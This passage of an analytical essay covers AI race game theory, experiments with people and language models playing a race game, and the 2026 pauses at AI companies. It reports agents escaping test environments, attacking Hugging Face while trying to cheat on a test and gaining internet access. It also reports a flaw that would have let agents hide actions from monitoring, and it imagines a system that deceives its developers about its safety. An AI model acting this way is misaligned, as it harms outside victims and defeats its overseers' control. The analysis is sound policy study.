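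Teams also differ in their enmity, or how much they mind a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy for a rival to build a safe AI as to build one itself. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI no better than a disaster.

With two teams that know each other's capability, the leader can take precautions only up to the point where the other team would rather drop its own precautions and overtake. That point is

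precautions = lead / enmity

with a maximum of 1. If the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 1, it takes precautions of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, because another team is more likely to be close behind the leader. If capabilities are spread at random over a range, the leader is ahead by an average of a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five. Extra teams matter most when skimping on safety affects the result more than skill does.

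Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is right behind it will drop nearly all its precautions, whereas one that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals has to choose precautions that suit the average case.

This model poorly represents developers who fear extinction. Its scale stops at an enmity of 1, so no team can consider a disaster worse than losing. Roussel and colleagues remove that limit and replace the sliding scale of precautions with a choice between pausing and racing. They attribute the trust dilemma in their results to the combination of these changes.

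### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Roussel and colleagues also let one state be ahead of the other. Depending on the size of the lead and the cost of a catastrophe, they find four outcomes:

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause, because each thinks racing too dangerous.
- **Preemption:** both race, usually because they are nearly level and fear being overtaken more than they fear a catastrophe. This includes the prisoner's dilemma.
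- **Trust:** both would pause if each could rely on the other.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.

People who warn against a unilateral stop have subversion in mind. Suppose a catastrophe means a loss of 300 points, as before, but Alder now has a lead that gives it a 90% chance of winning if both companies make the same choice. If both pause, Alder's average score is 90 and Birch's is 10. If Birch races instead, its chance of winning rises from 10% to 33%, and it gains three points, for a score of 13. Alder loses 38 points, for a score of 52, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 5%. Alder still keeps pausing, because racing too would lower its score to 32.

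Birch races even when it is certain that Alder will pause, so reassuring Birch would not help here. A share of the benefits might persuade it to pause. If Alder could credibly promise Birch 15% of the value of winning, Birch would do better by pausing as well.

The calculation also omits how much followers learn from leaders, so it overstates the likelihood of Subversion between distant rivals. This does little to reassure a leader whose American competitor is a few weeks behind.

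Roussel and colleagues are fairly optimistic about a moratorium because they think fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that governments founded after the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. These are weak evidence of how a government would act in a race. Signing a declaration or founding an institute requires much less sacrifice than giving up a lead, and most of the polls are of Americans.

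### Keeping pace with safety

In these games, each side chooses once, but real companies can change speed at any time and respond to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies what happens when they do. The two economists wrote it in September 2026, soon after Amodei called for pacing the frontier. They ask whether companies that care only about profit could slow down without government intervention.

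In the model, two companies each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger while the more capable company's technology is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard, or the rate at which disasters happen, stays the same or increases as capability moves further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

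A company's profits grow at a rate α when it advances at full speed and shrink at a rate β when its rival does, with α larger than β. If both race at full speed, each company's profits grow at α − β. If both pace, advancing exactly as fast as the safety threshold, their profits grow at a fraction g of that rate, or g(α − β). Racing therefore gives each company extra growth of (1 − g)(α − β), but it also brings a risk of losing everything.

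Fudenberg and Koh express that risk as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. Companies that start level on the threshold can keep pacing only if

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Above a second, higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, racing forever is no longer stable, because a company that is ahead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, which gives three regions.

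| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Low: below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Middle: 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| High: above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

Fudenberg and Koh consider a case with an effective hazard of 0.9. For each dollar a year of current profit, each company gets 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both would prefer to pace. But if the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced too. The units of time are arbitrary, so these values are meaningful only in comparison with each other. If each company expects the other to race, both will. This is the trust dilemma again, with companies that can change their minds at any time.

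The low region gives the most troubling reason why frightened developers keep building. At an effective hazard of 0.3, both companies race forever, and because the hazard never returns to zero, a disaster is certain to happen eventually. They accept this because the profits will probably come before the disaster, and they care less about later losses. They also count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would be readier to pace if they cared about the harm to everyone else.

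Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from ½ to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because companies that keep to the threshold give up much less growth. An effective hazard of 0.3 would then be enough to rule out permanent racing.

### Stopping too late

In this model, if companies pause when capability is already above the threshold, the danger continues until safety catches up. With g = ½, companies that pause one unit above the threshold remain in danger for two units of time.

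That wait can make pausing unattractive. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, the discount rate is 3, as in Fudenberg and Koh, and the other numbers are as before. Two evenly matched companies would then wait for safety only if the total chance of disaster during the wait was below about 11%. If they have gone so far past the threshold that the chance is higher, both do better by continuing to race, even though they would have paced if they had started on the threshold. Developers can therefore miss the point when slowing down would have been in their own interest.

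In the model, a company can't reduce its capability, so nothing corresponds to shutting down a system and deleting its weights. A real company might lower the hazard immediately by withdrawing its most dangerous system, but only if its rival also withdrew its equally capable one, because the hazard depends on whichever company is ahead.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), makes the more hopeful assumption that disaster strikes only when technology crosses some unknown line, so stopping ends the danger and companies can keep selling what they have already built. Even then, two companies that monitor each other badly could race until disaster is certain, because news of a stop would travel too slowly for the other company to respond in time, and neither would gain by stopping first. The result also depends on how confident each company is that its rival is rational.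 With little confidence, they always race to disaster. With moderate confidence, either stopping at once or racing to disaster is stable. With high confidence, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

### Hidden progress

AI companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their September model as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps the lead even if the rival then races too.

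In the middle region, pacing therefore lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the same numbers and a constant hazard above the threshold, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.6 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.2 at a hazard of 0.7. So companies need to learn about each other's progress sooner when the technology is less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

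This seems to contradict the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information makes a race more dangerous. But teams in that older model choose their precautions once and can't respond to what their rivals do, so learning that a rival is close can only frighten them into taking fewer precautions. When companies can respond, each knows that its rival would soon notice and respond if it sped up, so it has less to gain by doing so. Seeing how capable a rival is may still alarm a company, so the most useful information is probably whether the rival is keeping to the agreed speed.

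### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

Companies might race because they want to beat each other, or because each ignores the harm its own speed could do to the others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two causes. He models three equal companies during a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to spend on capability research. The first to finish has the best chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company means that none of them can win it.

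Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a company would accept it. If the three companies chose one speed together, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough to make up for getting their profits a month later. A racing company would demand about 8.3%:

0.25% for later profits + 0.50% for ignoring harm to rivals + 7.5% for worse odds of winning

The next table shows what happens when he removes each cause of racing.

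| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each company races | 50% | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each company counts all the harm its own research could do | 3.1% | 33% |
| One rule sets the same speed for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

Under the common rule, the takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18. Competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in risk between 75% and 6%, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. Removing the competition first closes 91% of the gap. If companies already count all the harm they could do, removing the competition closes only the remaining 39%.

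Gan acknowledges that these figures are illustrative. He took the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of competition for the prize to produce that result. The 7.5% therefore largely follows from his assumptions. When he starts from a 25% risk instead, the prize's average share of the gap falls to 44%. The more reliable finding is that the two causes multiply each other, which is why removing either one slows the companies so much.

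Gan also calculates that if one company alone slows to the speed the common rule would set, its two rivals cut their capability research from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

Economists disagree about whether rivals would slow down if one company did. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once the number of companies in the race passes a critical point, they keep racing even though they can expect AGI to do them more harm than good. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, summarizing the paper, says that a convincing commitment by one company to move more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize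 is large compared with what each company would have without winning it. Otherwise, they speed up.

Publishing research could slow development more than one company's restraint would. Gan calculates that if every company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the speed a common rule would set, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies would publish late or keep their best ideas private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the published findings, and criminals and small groups, who could use them.

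### People in a race game

All of these results assume that players calculate their own interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, paired them and analysed the choices of 338 people, each playing a company developing a technology.

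In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points each round, 2.4 rather than 1 if the opponent chose Safe and 2 rather than 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. A game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved further by the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level.

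Only the winner of the race could suffer a setback, and would then lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game is based on an earlier mathematical model, *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers who ignore safety also move faster but risk a disaster of their own.

At a maximum of 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe would average about 7 points each, compared with 59 for two who always chose Safe. Players still chose Unsafe often. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. A separate test of players' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

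The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous choice. By one estimate, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Players who had chosen Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later. There is weaker evidence that players who were behind took more risks than those ahead, as the paper's title suggests. The effect of race position was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

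Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The game's rules may also explain part of the effect of falling behind. Because only winners could suffer a setback, a player who was behind had less to lose by choosing Unsafe.

More importantly, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In the races that worry AI researchers, one developer's mistake could also kill its rivals, however careful they were. The experiment shows that people may copy a rival's risky choices to their own detriment, but not whether they would do so if a setback harmed everyone.

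### The same game with language models

Fernández Domingos and Han then joined a larger team that gave the game to AI models. The team's paper, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), compared 60 sequences of play from each of seven models with the human results. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
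| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Individual people varied far more than copies of the same model did. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as the humans, but its choices followed different patterns and depended much less on what the opponent had just done. Claude Sonnet 5 matched people most closely in that respect, but it chose Unsafe far less often than they did.

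Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which resembles the human pattern. When the instructions described the company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position. Adding players had no consistent effect across models.

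The models may not have understood the game well enough for these differences to mean much. When the researchers quizzed a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. It also behaved differently when they replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with arbitrary letters, although the rules were the same. Larger models would probably do better on the quiz. Even so, the results are better evidence of how models respond to a particular prompt than of what an AI company would do, or what a model would do if it were running one.

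### What the games leave out

Roussel and colleagues and Fudenberg and Koh consider only two players. With more players, a trust dilemma gets harder to solve, because each developer has to trust all the others. If a developer thinks each of five rivals is 90% likely to pause, the chance that all five do is only 59%, assuming they decide independently. In Gan's model, which allows for more companies, the reduction in hazard that a racing company demands for a month's delay rises from 5.0% with two companies to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four.

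Most of the models also assume that players can see what their rivals are doing, at least after a delay. Real governments would have to build ways to check, and the results on hidden progress suggest that a pause would depend heavily on how quickly those checks worked.

Countries and companies also face internal pressures when they make decisions. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government faces a presidential election every four years, which may push it towards choices that look good in the short term. A chief executive who wants to pause has to persuade investors and staff, and OpenAI's board met resistance from both when it tried to replace its chief executive in 2023. Such pressures could also favour a pause, for example if frightened employees threatened to leave.

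Developers may also disagree about how dangerous their work is, though the games usually give every player the same estimate of the risk. The least worried developer has the least reason to stop, so if six developers make honest but imperfect estimates, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to continue. Its rivals then have to decide whether to race against a developer that doesn't share their fear.

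Roussel and colleagues model a race that ends when one side succeeds. They acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence, creating a further risk of losing control. A careful winner would therefore end the danger only if it could also stop later systems or protect against them.

Finally, AI in all of these games is a prize for the winner or a source of accidents, and makes no decisions itself. A capable system with aims of its own could change the race by persuading its developers that it was safe, or by hiding faults that would have led them to pause. It might also do much of the research, in which case a company that wanted to slow down would be relying on the system's account of how fast it was progressing.

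## Have rival AI companies stopped when one of them did?

No leading AI company is publicly known to have stopped work because a competitor had. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model or paused some of their training, and each time at least one rival released a new model within two months. This is limited evidence of how rivals would respond to a real halt, because most of the pauses lasted only weeks and the rivals' models were probably well advanced when the pauses began.

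### The pauses of 2026

| When | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | What rivals did in the next two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June, announced in April | Anthropic's general release of Mythos | About four months | Too dangerous for the public, mainly because of its hacking ability | Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April. Sakana AI launched a system in June that it said matched Mythos |
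| Summer, announced on 18 August | OpenAI's training of its latest models | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible hacking ability | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon around 1 October |
| Summer, announced on 31 August | Some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Claude models had reached real systems during tests | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Google introduced Argon |
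| 20 September | OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access | Anthropic released Opus 5.5, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Google released four Gemini 4 models |
| November, in a prospectus of 26 October and an essay of 30 November | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Protecting the weights and improving alignment | After the prospectus, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November |

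The last row, Google's release of Gemini 4 Neon, shows that a rival was advancing quickly that autumn, but not how it responded to Anthropic's delay. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* notes that Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks. Financial Express' *Google Gemini 4 Neon Launched* describes it as a model for complex programming, research and office work, and it came out 12 days before Amodei's essay about the delay. Google could have known about the delay by then, because Anthropic had mentioned it in the prospectus for its stock market listing, but Google must have begun work on Neon well before the prospectus appeared. Opus 5.5 also shows a rival's pace rather than its response, because Anthropic released it two days into OpenAI's September pause, before OpenAI had announced the pause.

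In August, two leading AI companies had paused some of their work at about the same time. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the pauses to a caution flag in a motor race, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. Neither company seems to have been following the other. Each had discovered that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems, and each stopped the work that its incident had called into question.

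Restricting access to a powerful model is the only kind of restraint that clearly appeared at a second company. Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected users in April, and in the autumn Google restricted Argon, its most powerful Gemini 4 model, to a limited number of organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon*. Google may have had its own reasons, and it offered the other three models in the family to everyone. However, when OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August, Altman said that keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" was not a good strategy (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*).

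Limiting a release also does less than it may seem to. Anthropic still had Mythos and could go on developing its successors. According to the software blog techtrenches.dev, an unauthorised group got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. In an October post quoted by the blog, Amodei said that holding Mythos back had probably cost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, rivals used the time to catch up.

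### Does an escape make a developer stop?

In a 2024 blog post, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued that catching a model trying to escape might not persuade its developer to stop using it. He imagined a company whose models were already doing most of its research. Some staff would want to shut the model down, but others could blame the attempt on a quirk of training and point out that less careful competitors were close behind.

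OpenAI faced a milder version of this in July 2026, when its agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. It did more than Shlegeris's argument would suggest. It deactivated one of the models involved and halted training of its latest models for two weeks. AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports that the company also held back the largest training run it had ever planned while it checked that the resulting model would behave as expected. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives early evidence that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability as a second reason for caution. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and build attacks on them without human help.

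As one of these precautions, OpenAI planned to monitor its models' written reasoning more closely, which would take 20% more computing power. But the company was soon training frontier models again, and it began releasing Astra less than two months after the breach.

On 20 September another research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again, for 11 days. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. The agents found ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

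The company itself decided when the repairs were good enough. Three weeks later, Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of a pilot review they had done earlier in the year, which found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

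So Shlegeris was too pessimistic about short pauses, and so far he looks right about a lasting stop. The comparison is imperfect, though. The July breach had an outside victim and became international news, which put more pressure on OpenAI than a private discovery would have. But the agents were trying to cheat on a test, which staff would find less frightening than a model trying to escape human control for good. The pause was also less disruptive than the one in Shlegeris's scenario, where switching off the model would halt most of the company's research.

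### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic says its last stop of the year did not follow an accident. Amodei wrote that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January because it had decided to require better security and alignment first. The prospectus had given only security as a reason. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that it described a delay of more than a month to strengthen protection against the theft of weights and other intellectual property. Preventing theft keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, so a company that cared only about profit might do the same.

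Outsiders cannot check how long the delay was because, as techtrenches.dev points out, they never saw Anthropic's original schedule and won't see when training begins. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person asked whether the company might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Techtrenches.dev accepts that Anthropic changed something in its schedule, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

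There are other signs that Anthropic really changed its priorities. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, many of them from the teams that train its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These figures also come from Anthropic, but its employees would know if the staffing claims were false.

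Even a genuine delay may have had little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that the six-week delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. He thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale work continued, which Amodei said would make up for some of the lost time but far from all of it. When the big training run starts in January, researchers can apply whatever they have learned in the meantime.

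Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work. Lifland's group estimates that if this rule applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A short wait after each new model can therefore delay automation more than one longer delay to a single training run. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment, and techtrenches.dev notes that Amodei did not say anyone would check that the company followed it.

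A delay of two or three days is also a poor test of how rivals respond, because they gained little from it and had no strong reason to change speed.

### Race to the Top

Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on rivals adopting particular safety practices to compete for staff, not on their copying a pause. He says customers and journalists sometimes add to the pressure. He also says the approach works best for a leading company but works to some extent for any company.

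The clearest early example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. Anthropic committed to stronger safeguards for more capable models and said it would not release a model that was too risky until those safeguards were in place. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* says that other leading companies followed with their own policies. It also says that Anthropic later loosened its policy. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define the safeguards for each level of risk before reaching the level below. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had set capability thresholds for the next level but had not published the detailed warning signs it once promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original commitment.

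A second practice spread within days, about as fast as a Race to the Top could be expected to work. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. OpenAI soon made the same commitment, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed later that month, advocated similar steps for the whole industry, according to Amodei.

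The practice weakened somewhat along the way. Zvi calls the original commitment excellent but says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. According to Techtrenches.dev, when METR reported on its time inside Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Zvi's more basic objection is that Anthropic encourages its rivals to be safer, but by staying near the front it also encourages them to race to superintelligence. If its best practices are still far from good enough, as he believes, the racing does more harm than the safer practices do good. He also doubts some of the evidence from recruits. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever the company is known for, and then give other employers a false idea of what people care about.

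Scaling policies and evaluators spread easily because a company can adopt them and keep developing at nearly the same speed. A long training pause would slow it down much more. OpenAI's earlier pauses may have influenced Anthropic's November delay, in which case restraint did spread, but Amodei gives no sign of this.

### Marketing, or protection from competitors?

Techtrenches.dev treats the warnings as a sales pitch. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and 11 days later Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure, having first disclosed it to investors as a business risk. The blog lists other warnings that came around the time of a product launch or fundraising round, but concedes that this does not prove anyone timed them. Anthropic released models so often in 2026 that almost any essay would have appeared close to a release. The company's shares rose about 7% on the morning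 the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so we can infer little from the rise.

Siegler mentions other cynical explanations for the pauses in August. The companies may have wanted to cut their spending before selling shares to the public, or they may have run short of computing power. In either case, they would have given up less by pausing than it appeared.

Critics also accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that keep competitors out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it in 2025 of "regulatory capture", which means shaping an industry's rules to suit one's own company. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' concern that a slowdown would strengthen the leaders just as many others were trying to catch up. A company that has raised over $80 billion can also afford audits and waiting periods more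 easily than a newcomer can. Critics gained some evidence in October, when a leaked bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress turned out to override some state safety rules. The company promised to revise the bill.

The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, answers that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, while the argument over AI is public and most of its audience distrusts the industry. The accusation also fits Amodei's proposed law better than it fits the pauses, because a company that delays its own training gives competitors time to catch up rather than protecting itself from them. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals.

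### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI both take competitors into account in their safety policies. Anthropic's original scaling policy committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to relax its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

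Anthropic's condition for pausing, a significant lead over its rivals, would rarely be met because the leading American companies are often only weeks apart. If they all adopted the same rule while they were this close, none would have to pause, however dangerous their models became.

OpenAI's clause could lead companies to lower their safeguards toward those of the least careful one. Suppose Birch releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards. Alder, following the same clause, could then weaken its own until they were only slightly better than Birch's. The clause limits this by requiring Alder not to add meaningfully to the overall risk, but Alder itself would judge whether it had met that requirement.

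Companies have a reasonable case for making their promises to pause conditional. In a trust dilemma, "we will if you will" honestly describes what a company wants, and it puts the company at less of a disadvantage than pausing alone. But someone has to establish that the others have paused, and if every company waits for that proof, none will start. Techtrenches.dev said Anthropic would never have to keep an earlier pledge that applied only if every rival did the same.

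In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi similarly takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He adds that the company described using AI to improve AI as central to its business and said it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. The November delay went somewhat further than his reading suggests, since no rival had promised anything in return.

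Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and this promise does not mention competitors. He believes that AI can be built safely. Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he is confident of this, or how the company would find out that it was wrong.

### Could the companies agree to slow down together?

In late July 2026, after the first break-ins became public, more than 1,000 employees from all the major AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called on the US government to support a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that companies should coordinate to slow down as needed, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared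 safety standards.

The White House Accord was less ambitious. Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed it on 29 September. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures may catch a careless company, but they don't limit how fast it develops AI. The Accord is also voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty.

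Antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree privately to go further than this. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal whatever the companies' motives. A promise by Alder and Birch to delay their next models could look very much like such an agreement. Safety is not automatically a defence, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding by its members, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

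Altman has said that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption. In Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he says they can already accept independent auditors, for example, or write a safety case for a major training run before it starts. Antitrust law is no obstacle to these steps because a company can take them without making an agreement with a rival. Altman also says that pacing does not mean stopping. His answer therefore leaves open whether companies could lawfully agree to delay a model.

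Companies that fear breaking the law may also hesitate to share their training schedules with each other, though public reports by outside evaluators could partly make up for that. Congress could avoid much of the difficulty by granting an exemption, or by setting one limit for all developers so that they wouldn't need an agreement among themselves.

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and adjustable limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) notes that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also praises commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. According to techtrenches.dev, the document gives no numerical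 limit, timetable or means of enforcement.

An exemption would help only companies that wanted to slow down. Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate the pace of its development with several other laboratories, but that some laboratories might refuse.

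## Would other states follow a country that halted?

An American law could stop the American companies that Altman expects to refuse, but it couldn't stop Chinese companies such as DeepSeek or Moonshot. The standard objection to an American halt is that China would keep going and take the lead. No government has yet halted frontier AI development, so the evidence on how a rival state would respond comes from forecasts, official statements and reactions to much smaller steps.

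### The China objection

In September 2026, soon after Amodei called for pacing AI development, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports his remark in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes President Trump's shorter version of the argument, "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

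Amodei partly shares the objection, calling it his "toughest dilemma" that China and other adversaries might not slow down too. In a passage Lifland quotes, he also considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The objection assumes that China wants to build the most powerful AI first, and that Chinese companies could keep their pace with nobody ahead of them. Technology companies have done much to spread the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if the US restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese competitors. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data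 company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War."

These companies stood to gain from the argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) gives a better reason to doubt it, which is that the two countries have different goals. Chinese policymakers have strong reasons to focus on making chips domestically and cutting costs, and China leads in physical AI, such as robots. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the belief that China would not slow down if America did "complete BS".

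Still, Chinese companies might build a dangerous system even if their government had other priorities. In June, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tang Jie of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) replied that it "won't take that long".

### How much of its lead would the United States keep?

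ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis questions the assumption about speed, because Chinese companies have gained so much by following American ones. It considers two ways the United States could slow down, neither of which is a full halt.

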